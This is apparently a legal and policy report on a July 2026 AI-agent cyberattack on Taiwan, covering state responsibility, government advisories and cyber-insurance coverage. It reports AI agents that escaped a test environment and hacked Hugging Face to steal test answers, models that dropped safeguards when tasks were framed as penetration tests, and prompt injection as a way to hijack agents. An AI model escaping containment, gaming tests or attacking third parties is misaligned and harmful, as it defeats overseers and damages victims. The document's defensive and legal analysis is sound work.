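Kenny Huang of the Taiwan Network Information Center told CNN that every country still had significant gaps in its preparation for AI attacks, including in its legal frameworks. *When AI Agents Attack*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), argues that existing rules assume people control an operation and investigators can trace their intent to a state. Tracing intent becomes much harder if an agent picks its own targets or escalates on its own.

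This is mostly a problem of proof. Csernatoni and Pawlak accept that states remain responsible for the operations they deploy, and attribution under Article 4 does not depend on what the state organ intended. Intent matters when the obligation requires it, as the prohibition of genocide does, but most rules that a cyberattack might break have no comparable requirement. The tool argument therefore works well as long as the agent does roughly what its operator asked.

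The law is less clear when the agent goes further. Agents did this repeatedly in 2026. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a summer in which AI agents hacked into third parties during tests of their cyber skills. Rosen and Kraprayoon's *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) warns that agents could escape their operators' control and be impossible to shut down, and calls for clear lines of responsibility before that happens.

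Article 7, the obvious comparison, makes a state responsible when an organ, or a body with governmental authority, exceeds its powers or disobeys orders while acting in its official role. In the Caire case of 1929, two Mexican officers shot a French citizen after failing to extort money from him. An arbitral commission held Mexico responsible because the men had acted under cover of their rank and used means that their position gave them. By the same reasoning, a state should hardly be able to deny responsibility for a program that its officer started, even if the program acted against instructions.

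Strictly, Article 7 does not apply to the program, which is not an organ or an empowered body. But it isn't needed when a military unit launches the agent, because the launch is the unit's own act and what the agent does next is a consequence of that act. Marques would hold the state responsible only for consequences that were reasonably foreseeable. He gives the example of Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iranian centrifuges and then spread beyond its target. Spread of that kind was a known risk of such software, so in his view the state that released it is responsible for the spread.

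Foreseeability is a sensible limit, but it isn't in the Articles' rules on attribution. It is better understood as part of deciding whether a state breached an obligation and what damage it must repair. In practice, governments have not been lenient about malware that spreads out of control. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine in 2017 that caused billions of dollars in losses worldwide, and treated its spread as a reason for harsher criticism.

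An attack might not count as the state's act if someone else hijacked the agent that carried it out. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. The agents in Taiwan looked up techniques in public databases while they worked, so in principle a stranger could have planted text that redirected them. Marques argues that this would rarely excuse the state, because such manipulation is a known weakness. Only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented form of it might break the link between the state and the attack.

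Autonomy could change the outcome mainly when a state uses a contractor. Article 7 does not cover private people acting under Article 8. A state that gives a contractor lawful instructions is not normally responsible for the contractor's unlawful departures from them, unless it had effective control of the operation. Suppose a ministry asked a company to copy records from one Taiwanese portal, and the company's AI agents then scanned the nuclear safety agency unprompted. The copying would be the state's act, but the scan might not be, because nobody in government, and perhaps nobody in the company, asked for it. If the ministry had instead asked for whatever the agents could reach in Taiwan's government, the scan would be within its instructions.

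A ministry could exploit this to avoid responsibility by writing narrow orders and letting the agents go beyond them. The best counterargument is that a client who knows the contractor will use autonomous agents has, in effect, authorised some actions beyond the orders. No court has considered that argument. Dream's archive might show what the operator told the agents to do, but the legal question would depend on what an official told the operator, and those instructions could have been spoken rather than written.

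### Why spying is treated differently from disruption

Article 2 also requires that the act breach an international obligation, which may be harder for Taiwan to show than attribution. International law has no general ban on espionage, though nearly all states punish foreign spies under their own laws. The Tallinn Manual concludes that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the way a state carries it out may.

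Copying personnel records from a justice ministry is a fairly typical intelligence operation. Shutting down a power station or wiping a ministry's files would be much harder to defend legally, because most lawyers would see it as a violation of the victim's sovereignty. The most serious attacks could count as a use of force. Marques notes that governments including Australia, Estonia, France and the United States judge this mainly by an attack's effects, such as deaths, physical destruction or severe disruption of critical infrastructure. Nobody has reported such effects from the July attack.

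Governments disagree about whether less severe intrusions break international law. France says that another state's unauthorised entry into French systems can violate French sovereignty even if it causes no damage. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. The takeover of 85 Taiwanese accounts could therefore be unlawful under France's position but only an unfriendly act under Britain's.

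AI agents may make it easier for a state to cross from spying into disruption by accident. An agent sent to copy files could crash the server that holds them, or keep expanding until it interferes with something important. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* argues that autonomy raises no fundamentally new legal issues but increases the risk that a state will break the law, because unintended effects become more likely. A state that wanted only to spy would have good reason to limit what its agents can do.

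### What attribution permits

A government can protest, expel diplomats, refuse visas or cut off aid without proof that another state broke international law. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. Many sanctions are also retorsion, but some, such as freezing another state's assets, may breach a treaty or that state's immunity and then need a stronger justification.

That justification is usually a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes in response to another state's wrong. An example would be breaking into foreign servers to stop an attack. The Articles set strict conditions:

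- The other state must actually be responsible for a wrongful act. A government that gets attribution wrong acts at its own risk and may itself have broken the law.
- The aim must be to make the other state meet its obligations, including any duty to repair the damage. Punishment is not a permitted aim.
- The injured state must first demand that the other comply, then give notice and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.
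- The response must be in proportion to the injury and must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

These conditions are poorly suited to a four-day attack. The operation had probably ended by the time Taiwan's government began sending warnings on 20 July. A countermeasure could still have aimed at reparation or a promise not to repeat the attack, but only if the theft broke international law. Private companies cannot take countermeasures, so these rules would not protect an energy company that hacked back.

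The right to armed self-defence requires an armed attack, which is an even higher threshold. Su Tzu-yun, a researcher at Taiwan's state-run defence institute, proposed in the Taipei Times in August 2025 that Taiwan treat a cyberattack as an act of war if it caused "real harm or loss of life". The July 2026 attack would not qualify on any ordinary reading of those words.

### Whether China had to stop an attack from its territory

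A state may be at fault for failing to stop private hackers even when their acts are not its own. This principle, which lawyers call due diligence, goes back to the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. The 2015 UN report includes a similar expectation for cyberattacks, but as a voluntary norm. The Tallinn Manual treats due diligence as binding law, while Britain and Israel have questioned whether a binding rule exists for cyber operations.

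The Court applied such a duty in the Srebrenica judgment. It held Serbia responsible for doing nothing to prevent the killings, though not for the killings themselves, because Serbia had influence over the killers and knew of the danger. The Court stressed that a state must make reasonable efforts but does not have to succeed. However, that duty came from the Genocide Convention, so it doesn't automatically apply to hacking.

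For the Taiwan attack, an accuser would first have to show that the operator worked from China, which the public evidence does not establish, and then that the authorities knew. Four days is very little time to learn of an operation and stop it. And if China could have stolen the records itself as espionage without breaking international law, it is hard to argue that it had a legal duty to stop somebody else from stealing them.

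The duty would apply more strongly if a known hacker continued to attack. Once Unit 42 had publicly placed the operator known as knaithe in Zhuhai, the Chinese authorities could not easily claim ignorance of that operator's later attacks. Just Security has published a broader argument that states must arguably take care when they allow companies to develop or deploy AI agents on their territory. This argument could also apply to the companies that make the models. According to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), Western AI platforms refused the Zhuhai operator's offensive tasks, while DeepSeek's model carried out attacks. It is unsettled whether a state must require its AI companies to build in such refusals, and few governments would currently accept that obligation.

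### Taiwan's place in these rules

The Articles give the right to take countermeasures to an "injured State", and whether Taiwan is a state has long been disputed. It has a population, a territory and a government that runs its own affairs, which meets most of the traditional criteria for statehood. But only about a dozen countries have formal diplomatic relations with it, and it has had no seat at the UN since 1971, when the General Assembly recognised Beijing's representatives as the only lawful ones for China. James Crawford, who guided the Articles through the Commission as special rapporteur, argued in his own writing that Taiwan was not a state, partly because it had never clearly declared itself separate from China, but he did not conclude that it had no protection under international law.

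Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it would consider an attack from the mainland an internal matter to which the rules between states do not apply. Few of Taiwan's partners would accept that as an excuse for a destructive attack. But a government that does not recognise Taiwan as a state would find it awkward to declare that China had violated Taiwanese sovereignty.

Taiwan also has almost nowhere to bring a claim. Only states can be parties to cases at the International Court of Justice. Even if Taiwan were accepted as a state, the Court would need both sides' consent, and China does not accept the Court's general jurisdiction. China also has a veto at the UN Security Council. Taiwan had no expert in the groups that wrote the 2015 and 2021 reports, so it had no formal say in the standard of evidence that others might expect it to meet.

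Taiwan's partners could help, but the law is also unclear on what they may do. Article 48 lets states that were not injured invoke responsibility when the obligation protects a collective interest or is owed to the whole international community. Article 54 leaves open whether those states may take countermeasures as well as "lawful measures". Estonia has argued that they may take countermeasures to support an injured state, and France has disagreed. Neither article is likely to apply to a theft of personnel files, because any duty the theft breached would probably be owed to Taiwan alone.

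*Resilience Is Deterrence*, a Hudson Institute paper by Hsu and Saunders, notes that the region has no institutional framework for shared cyber defence or coordinated retaliation if someone attacks Taiwan. Japan and the United States have had an understanding since 2019 that a serious cyberattack could trigger their defence treaty, but Taiwan has had no defence treaty with the United States since 1980. Its partners can still protest or impose sanctions after an attack, because retorsion (unfriendly but lawful retaliation) does not depend on Taiwan's status or on proof that China broke the law.

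## What Taiwan and other governments did

Taiwan's government treated the July attack mainly as a technical problem. It warned its agencies, drew up guidelines and increased monitoring, but did not blame any state or announce retaliation. Other governments did far more about AI-run attacks that autumn, but mostly because of intrusions into their own systems.

### Who handles a cyberattack in Taiwan

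MODA sets cyber security policy for Taiwan's civilian government. Its Administration for Cyber Security oversees how other agencies protect themselves, and the Taipei Times credits it with detecting the July attack. The National Institute of Cyber Security, a public body that MODA supervises, provides technical help and sent the July warnings. The National Security Bureau, Taiwan's main intelligence agency, tracks foreign hackers.

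This division of work may partly explain why MODA said only that the attackers came from overseas. Its main task is to make agencies' systems safe again, and it has less reason than the Bureau to name a foreign government. The Bureau names China, at least in its annual totals. In January it reported that Chinese attacks on key infrastructure had risen 6 percent in 2025 and that some had coincided with military drills, according to Blanchard and Satter. The Bureau does not appear to have published a finding about the July operation, and the fact that no culprit has been officially named could matter in an insurance dispute.

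### What MODA announced in August

In its 13 August statement, MODA said the government had set guidelines for protecting against AI-driven attacks and strengthened monitoring across agencies to block them early. Blanchard and Satter give no details of the guidelines, such as whether agencies must follow them or by when, so it is hard to judge how much difference they made.

The monitoring probably matters more than the guidelines. Guidelines can help an agency remove weak points in advance, but only quick detection could have interrupted a four-day operation. The institute's warnings came too late for that, though they could still have helped other agencies search their own records for the same attackers. A good measure of progress would be the number of hours between an AI agent's first scan and a warning to every other agency, but MODA has not released this figure for July.

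### What the law already required

Taiwan's Cyber Security Management Act, in force since 2019, covers government agencies, state-owned companies and providers of critical infrastructure, but not the military or the intelligence services. Each body must write a security plan that matches its assigned level of risk. Government agencies must also put a senior official in charge of security. An agency that hires an IT supplier must supervise the supplier's security, which matters here because the July agents also targeted government suppliers.

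The rules under the Act require agencies to report an incident within an hour of learning about it. Agencies then have 72 hours to contain the damage or restore their systems, or 36 hours if the incident is serious. An hour is fast enough even for an attack by AI agents, but the hour starts only when somebody notices the intrusion. The containment deadlines look slow, since the whole July operation took about 96 hours.

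The legislature had already amended the Act in August 2025. Among other changes, the amendment put MODA in charge of the law and restricted agencies' use of products that endanger national cyber security. The measures MODA announced in August 2026 did not include another amendment, and it is unclear whether the government has proposed one since.

In an August editorial, the Taipei Times called for stronger legislation, several layers of defence, backup systems and real-time sharing of intelligence about AI attacks between countries. It did not say what a new law should add to the existing one. Its case for sharing intelligence is better, because hackers used the Hermes framework against Thailand's finance ministry at about the same time as the attack on Taiwan, and a quick exchange of technical details might have helped both governments.

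Kenny Huang of the Taiwan Network Information Center saw gaps in every country's preparation, and the breaches in Washington that autumn suggest he was right.

### The November breaches

Taiwan lost much more data in November than in the July attack. On 11 November, *AI助駭客偷百萬個資 數發部：慎防精準詐騙* (2026), in 台灣大紀元, the Taiwanese edition of the Epoch Times, reported that attacks on more than ten companies and online platforms had exposed over a million personal records. The next day, the newspaper's *AI加速網攻 逾800萬筆個資外洩* (2026) put the total at more than eight million. The second article refers to incidents in both the public and private sectors, which may explain part of the increase. Eight million records is roughly 3,000 times as many as the July agents copied, although one person can appear in several records.

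Both headlines emphasized AI's role, but the official comment was weaker. Chou Chih-ho (周智禾), deputy head of the Administration for Cyber Security, said that hackers' use of AI to assist attacks had become an international trend. That is a reasonable description of 2026, but it doesn't establish that hackers used AI in any particular Taiwanese breach, let alone that agents ran one from start to finish. MODA's more practical warning was about targeted fraud, in which a criminal who knows what somebody bought last week can make a much more convincing phone call.

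The Cyber Security Management Act would not cover most online shops, because they are neither public bodies nor critical infrastructure. They fall under a separate law on personal data. Stricter rules for government agencies will not be enough if Taiwan's legislators want to respond to the events of November as well as the July attack.

### What the Five Eyes agencies had said before July

On 1 May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. It was the partnership's first guidance specifically on AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026). The guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents (A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint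 guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, 2026).

The guidance covers the harm that an organisation's own agents might do. The main recommendations listed by CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber agency, include denying agents broad access to sensitive data and monitoring them continuously. A ministry that followed all of the guidance in July could still have lost its personnel records to an attacker's agents. The guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Crowell & Moring told clients to keep records of how they had reduced the risks and to expect growing pressure to comply.

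The partnership's second text was closer to what happened in Taiwan. On 22 June, nine days before the attack began, the heads of the agencies warned business leaders that the most advanced AI models would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They did not quite predict that AI-run attacks would be common within months, but their forecast was still good.

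The agencies urged leaders to take five steps: expose fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, deal with outdated systems, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledged that these steps were "not new", but asked organisations to take them sooner.

### ARTEX and the intrusions of the autumn

Much of the alarm that followed was about ARTEX, an open-source framework released in the summer of 2026 for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a team of agents turns it into commands and runs them. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), ARTEX has no AI model of its own and works with outside ones. Attackers mostly chose cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.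 These models had no visible safeguards when a user presented the job as a penetration test.

The FBI said the abuse of ARTEX began no later than August and listed victims in government, finance, defence, energy and several other sectors. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged, administrator-level access less than three hours after choosing a target. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

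In *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, Greig (2026) reported that the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool. The developer made the code unavailable on 8 October, but this made little difference because other people had already copied and adapted it, and a commercial version was on sale. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers, so the figure measures the tool's spread rather than the number of people attacking with it.

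In the United States, *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) connected ARTEX with breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, a non-profit that runs school tests. The departments of Defense, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture also disclosed breaches that autumn, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). These breaches cannot all be attributed to AI agents, because Greig's list covers recent breaches in general and CISA declined to say how many federal agencies the AI tools had affected.

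Microsoft observed a group based in Cambodia using ARTEX against financial institutions, and later reported that prominent Chinese state-backed groups had adopted it too. Because different kinds of attackers have used ARTEX, finding it on a network does little to show who is behind an attack, as with Hermes in Taiwan.

### CISA's alert and the FBI campaign

On 30 November CISA issued an alert about agentic offensive frameworks, its term for ARTEX and similar tools. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the agency said it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It concluded that the tools let attackers work faster, against more organisations and along more routes at once, but had not changed the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they look for.

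Most of CISA's advice is close to the Five Eyes list from June. CISA recommends that organisations use login methods that resist phishing, such as physical security keys, and divide their networks so that one compromised system does not give attackers access to the rest. Two other suggestions are more relevant to attacks by AI agents. CISA advises organisations to watch for sudden bursts of activity, which are typical of automated tools. It also advises them to decide in advance who may cut off a system during an attack, and to test that step, so that staff don't have to find a manager if an attack comes at night.

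CISA "urges" these measures but does not order them. The alert also cites a separate directive on security updates, which is binding on federal civilian agencies. CISA cannot issue binding directives to a city government or a private power company.

The FBI launched its Countershift campaign on the same day. Caputo (2026) broke the news in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*, quoting officials who called the campaign a "whole-of-government effort". Sanders (2026) reports in *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks* that it runs until 1 March and involves all 55 FBI field offices, with help from CISA and the National Security Agency. Any organisation can take part, from large corporations to family shops and local police forces.

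The FBI's campaign describes six changes in how attackers work and pairs each with a defensive action (gHale, 2026, *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace*). Topics include stolen software credentials, tampered updates, impersonation, and the danger of connecting AI tools to sensitive systems. The FBI also wants victims to contact it sooner, because many do so only after an attack is over. Brett Leatherman, who heads its cyber division, said early reports would let the bureau warn others, a point Constantin (2026) also stressed in *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*. Participation is voluntary, whereas an agency covered by Taiwan's Act must report within an hour.

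John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, was sceptical of the FBI's Countershift initiative. In comments published in *Examining FBI's New "Countershift" Cyber Resilience Initiative* (The IT Nerd, 2026), he said that such campaigns usually achieve very little because they tend to reach people who already agree. He thought the recommendations were solid and was somewhat encouraged that several agencies were involved. But he said many American towns cannot afford to carry out the recommendations, and he wanted the government to provide money for defences as well as advice.

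On 5 December the FBI extended its warning beyond ARTEX in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). The notice uses "super intelligence" to refer to the AI in the attackers' tools, without implying that the tools are cleverer than people. It lists about 100 internet addresses that defenders can look for in their records, with a caution that attackers may since have abandoned some of them. Outside experts found this kind of detail lacking in Dream's report on Taiwan.

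The most important new advice in the FBI's notice is to respond faster by automating basic containment, such as cancelling a stolen password or isolating an infected computer, and having staff review the action afterwards. To defend against prompt injection, the FBI also recommends that any of a company's own AI tools that read emails or other outside material should need human approval to make payments or change records.

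### Britain, the rest of Europe and the G7

On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. He said AI could now find and exploit weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in step with the number of newly discovered flaws.

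Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. This may be compatible with the agency's earlier statement, because victims often discover or report an intrusion weeks after it happens. The paper is guidance for organisations on defending themselves and places no new legal duty on them.

Reports from elsewhere in Europe contain more warnings than measures. 商傳媒's *AI自主攻擊入侵美聯邦機構 CISA發布指引急防「機器速度」威脅* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign news, describes three of them:

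- Italy's cyber security agency observed an operation in which six agents worked together. One coordinated the others, which looked for targets, scanned them for weaknesses and broke in.
- Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed for the first time that intruders had used AI agents, in at least two sectors of the economy.
- Claudia Plattner, president of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, warned of a flood of new attacks once such tools became cheap and widespread.

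The Italian case is the most like Taiwan's, since Dream also described a team of agents with separate tasks. But the Taiwanese summary is brief and second-hand, and does not establish whether the Italian operation succeeded.

In October, the G7 finance ministers agreed to hold tabletop exercises on AI attacks against banks, according to *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026). In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an imaginary crisis and decide what each of them would do. It can expose gaps, such as two regulators who each expect the other to act, but it does not test whether a bank's computers would withstand the attack. Sellers compared the planned scenarios to the catastrophes that cyber insurers have modelled for years.

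### Whether the Taiwan attack prompted any of this

There is little evidence that the attack prompted government measures outside Taiwan. The table lists the main foreign measures of 2026, all of them advisory or voluntary for private companies.

| Measure | Whom it addresses | Main request | Mention of the Taiwan attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance, 1 May | Organisations that build or use AI agents | Restrict and monitor the agents | None possible, as it came earlier |
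| Five Eyes statement, 22 June | Boards and executives | Do the basics faster | None possible, as it came earlier |
| G7 exercises, agreed in October | Financial authorities and probably banks | Rehearse an AI attack | Unknown |
| FBI alert on ARTEX, 13 November | Organisations with systems exposed to the internet | Protect exposed systems and suppliers | None in its description of the threat |
| British guidance, 24 November | Organisations of all kinds | Follow established good practice | None in press accounts |
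| CISA alert, 30 November | Organisations and the staff who defend their networks | Reduce exposure and prepare to contain attacks | None |
| FBI Countershift, from 30 November | Businesses, utilities and public bodies | Take six defensive actions and report early | None in launch coverage |
| FBI notice, 5 December | Mainly organisations with exposed systems | Automate basic containment | None in its description of the threat |

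The dates also suggest causes other than the Taiwan attack, which ended before any of the periods the agencies described. The FBI dated the abuse of ARTEX from August and the wider run of AI attacks from October, while the British agency dated the rise it reported from September. CISA's alert named five frameworks, but not OpenClaw or Hermes. Searching network records for "artex", as the FBI suggested, would not have found the July agents.

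The Taiwan attack may still have influenced American officials privately, through news reports or intelligence that was shared but never published. But Countershift and the CISA alert were probably not reactions to it, since the breaches at American agencies gave officials enough reason to act.

### Whether ordinary advice is enough

Almost all these governments said the answer to AI-run attacks was to apply established security practice properly. The NCSC went furthest, saying that good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen and that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

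The Taiwan attack mostly supports this view. The agents took techniques from public databases, and MODA's July bulletin said the hackers exploited existing flaws in individual websites. Nobody has reported that they discovered a new kind of weakness. Dream said the agents extracted scores of passwords, which are much less useful to a thief if each account also requires a physical key. They moved from one portal to 21 connected systems, which a better-divided network would have made harder. An ordinary defence worked at least once, when a login requirement blocked a backdoor that the agents tried to use.

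Agents exploit small lapses far more reliably than people do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ministry runs 200 online systems and that each has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that would let an intruder in. A human team with time to test 20 of them has about an 18 percent chance of finding a way in. Agents that test all 200 have about an 87 percent chance. To get back to 18 percent, the ministry would have to cut the chance of a flaw in each system to 0.1 percent. This assumes that the flaws are independent and that a test always finds them, which is not exactly true of real systems. But it shows how the old advice can still be correct, even though an organisation may have to follow it about ten times as thoroughly to stay as safe as before.

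Keeping software patched is also becoming more work. 商傳媒 cites industry figures of 17,000 newly recorded software flaws in October 2026, up from 4,000 a year earlier. AI can help defenders find and fix flaws, but somebody still has to install each update without breaking the systems that depend on the software, and an old government website may have nobody assigned to do that.

Established practice is also too slow in places. If attackers can gain privileged access in under three hours, an organisation that waits for a morning meeting to decide on its response will probably act too late. The NCSC noted that current agent tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but early detection helps only if the organisation acts on it. The FBI's advice to automate containment therefore goes beyond the basics. However, a false alarm could shut down a hospital's records system, and an attacker who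 understood the rules might trigger one on purpose. Organisations that provide essential services would need to test automated containment carefully before relying on it.

Some attacks will succeed even against a careful organisation. According to Greig, Amazon reported in November that Chinese hackers had used Cairn, another framework on CISA's list, while breaching several Asian universities, and had apparently discovered a zero-day vulnerability. Prompt updating doesn't protect against a zero-day, because no update for the flaw exists yet, but a divided network and quick containment would still limit the damage. If agents start to find such flaws regularly, the NCSC will need to revise its "nearly everything".

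## Whether a policy covers an attack run by software

Most American cyber policies would probably cover a break-in by AI agents if someone outside the company launched them and no exclusion applied. Coverage is less certain under policies that define the attacker as a person, and no court appears to have ruled on such a policy. A company has a weaker claim if its own AI agent causes the loss, though news reports often conflate the two situations.

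### What has to happen before a policy pays

An insuring agreement promises payment only when a defined event causes a covered loss. To claim for lost income under a cyber form from the insurer Beazley (2021), for example, a business would have to show that it lost the income "as a result of a security breach or system failure" that it "first discovers during the policy period". This discovery rule can help victims of fast attacks. If AI agents broke into a company between 1 and 4 July and the company noticed on 20 July, it would claim on the policy in force on 20 July.

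Cyber policies use different terms for the event they cover. In *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker*, the law firm Morgan Lewis lists "security failure", "privacy event", "unauthorized access" and "network interruption" as common ones, and warns that their wording differs materially between policies. Many forms define a security breach as a failure of the policyholder's computer security to prevent unauthorised access, while others also specify who caused it.

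The policy must also cover the kind of loss the attack causes, which can be unusual when AI agents carry it out. In early July the security firm Sysdig reported what it believed was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. The agent took more than 600 actions and destroyed a company's database. It displayed the encryption key once and then discarded it, so paying a ransom could not have recovered the data. Artzt and deVadoss point out in *Agentic AI and the law* that cover for ransom payments was useless here, and the loss fell under cover for lost data and business interruption.

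No outage was reported in the July attack on Taiwan, so an insured company in the same position would have claimed mainly for investigators, lawyers and the cost of notifying people. Its business interruption cover might have paid nothing.

### Forms that name a person and forms that do not

Some American policy forms describe a human intruder. Chubb's *CyberSecurity Coverage Part* (2010) has a clause about losses from "a natural person or an entity who has accessed a System without authorization". PropertyCasualty360's *Financial Institutions Information Security Protection Policy* (2016) analyses a policy for banks and similar firms that defines a security breach partly as the acquisition of personal information by "an unauthorized person".

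The word "entity" makes the Chubb clause a little wider. It normally means a company or other organisation, so it could cover a government agency or hacking firm whose AI agents carried out the attack, but applying it to the agents themselves would be a stretch. Both examples are also weak evidence of what policies companies held in 2026, because they are old and insurers have since rewritten many of their forms.

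Other policy forms don't mention an attacker in the promise to pay. Examples are Beazley's business interruption clause and the 2026 cyber endorsement from the Oregon State Bar's Professional Liability Fund (OSB PLF), which insures lawyers. The endorsement pays for claims against them for "a Data Breach" or "a Security Breach".

A reader still has to check how the policy defines each term. One of Beazley's US wordings pays response costs after an "actual or reasonably suspected data breach or security breach", and does not mention who caused it. The same wording refers elsewhere to information accessed by "an unauthorized person", but only to describe the kind of law that obliges a company to notify people after a breach. It would be odd to read that phrase as limiting the cover to human intruders.

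In June, before the attack on Taiwan, Tim Johnson of Browne Jacobson warned that many cyber policies contain these definitions, with unintended consequences "either way", according to Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning*. A narrow definition of "hacker" reduces cover if the word appears in an insuring agreement but increases it if the word appears in an exclusion. If a property policy excluded damage by hackers and defined them as people, its insurer might have to pay for an AI attack that it had meant to leave to cyber insurers.

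Johnson is right that such definitions exist, but it is unclear how common they are. Reed Smith, a law firm that advises policyholders, went further, writing in 2025 that most insuring clauses refer to unauthorised access by a person. Neither Johnson nor the firm quotes any policy wording. Fenwick, another law firm, says many insurers treat AI as an extension of traditional cyber risks such as unauthorised access. A count of policies in force would show how common the definitions are, but nobody appears to have published one.

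### The case for refusing a claim

An insurer whose policy has a "person" definition could rely on the ordinary meaning of the word. American courts have resisted stretching similar words to include AI. In 2022 the federal appeals court for patent cases held that an AI system could not be an "individual", and so could not be an inventor. In 2025 an appeals court in Washington held that copyright law requires a human author. Those cases concerned statutes, but an insurer could argue that a business buying a policy should expect "person" to exclude AI too. That argument is stronger if the policy says "natural person".

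The burden of proof would also favour the insurer here, since the policyholder would have to prove that a human intruder was involved and might have evidence only of software.

Rosanes argues more broadly in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that most current policy wordings require either an unauthorised human or malicious code that a human deployed. His example is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, an AI software company. Agents that OpenAI had created for a security test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. About 700 agents took part, and nobody had told them to attack the company.

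Those facts favor an insurer much more than the facts of the Taiwan attack do, because no person aimed the agents at the victim. It is also less clear what counts as malicious code. A conventional virus runs on the victim's computer, but an agent can run on someone else's machine and send ordinary-looking commands over the internet, so the victim may never host a harmful program. Hugging Face has not said publicly whether it made an insurance claim.

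### Why a court would probably find cover

The simplest answer to the insurer is that a person deployed the agents. In the Taiwan attack, people assembled the framework and, by most accounts, picked at least the first target. A court could reasonably find that those people used software to gain access to the systems.

Criminal law has an old precedent for that reasoning. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without further instructions. It reached thousands of machines that he had not individually chosen. In 1991 an appeals court upheld his conviction for intentionally accessing computers without authorisation. That decision would not bind a court hearing an insurance dispute, but the court would have trouble explaining why launching a worm counts as accessing a computer when launching an AI agent does not.

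Rosanes largely accepts this point. He writes that standard policies commonly cover AI-powered attacks because a human is directing the AI. That argument is weaker for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's staff started the agents but did not direct the attack.

Under many policy forms, this argument does not arise, because cover depends on the access and not on who gained it. Hopkins, an insurance lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, explains in *AI-related risks* (2026) that the presence of AI is not itself the insured event. A company can present its claim as a security breach, a system failure or a privacy incident, even if AI played a critical part. If the July agents had taken over 85 accounts at an insured company, the company could show unauthorised access without proving anything about the intruder.

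Johnson's own firm, Browne Jacobson, takes a fairly moderate position. *When AI goes off-script*, its August article listing Johnson as the contact, says cyber policies have "broadly kept pace" with attacks in which people use AI as a tool, and that the real uncertainty is over fully autonomous agents. The attack on Taiwan falls somewhere between the two. A claim would be easier the closer a court came to accepting the government's description of the attack as "hybrid".

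Under a rule called *contra proferentem*, American courts usually interpret unclear policy wording against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it. The policyholder only has to show that its reading is reasonable, not that it is the best one. If a policy covers the acts of "a hacker" without defining the term, a company attacked by agents has a strong argument that it is covered. If the policy specifies "a natural person", the company must argue that "accessed" includes access through software, which still seems reasonable when somebody launched the agents on purpose.

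Some courts apply the rule less readily when a large company negotiated the wording with its own lawyers, and some first look for other evidence of what the two sides intended. English courts tend to use it only when other methods of interpretation fail, so a company with a policy under English law has less reason to rely on it.

An insurer would also find it awkward to dispute whether a person or software carried out the attack, because the victim's logs may not show which. In theory this uncertainty hurts the policyholder, which has to prove its claim, but insurers routinely pay for ordinary intrusions in which the attacker is never identified. A court would be unlikely to require a victim to identify a human attacker only because AI might have been involved.

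### Whether any court has decided the point

No published decision appears to settle whether a cyber policy covers an attack by AI agents. Rosanes wrote, after OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face breach, that no major claim over an AI agent had yet led to a ruling. Browne Jacobson describes a dispute over a data breach at UK Biobank, a British health research database, in which the central issue became what triggers cover, but it doesn't mention a ruling or any role for AI agents.

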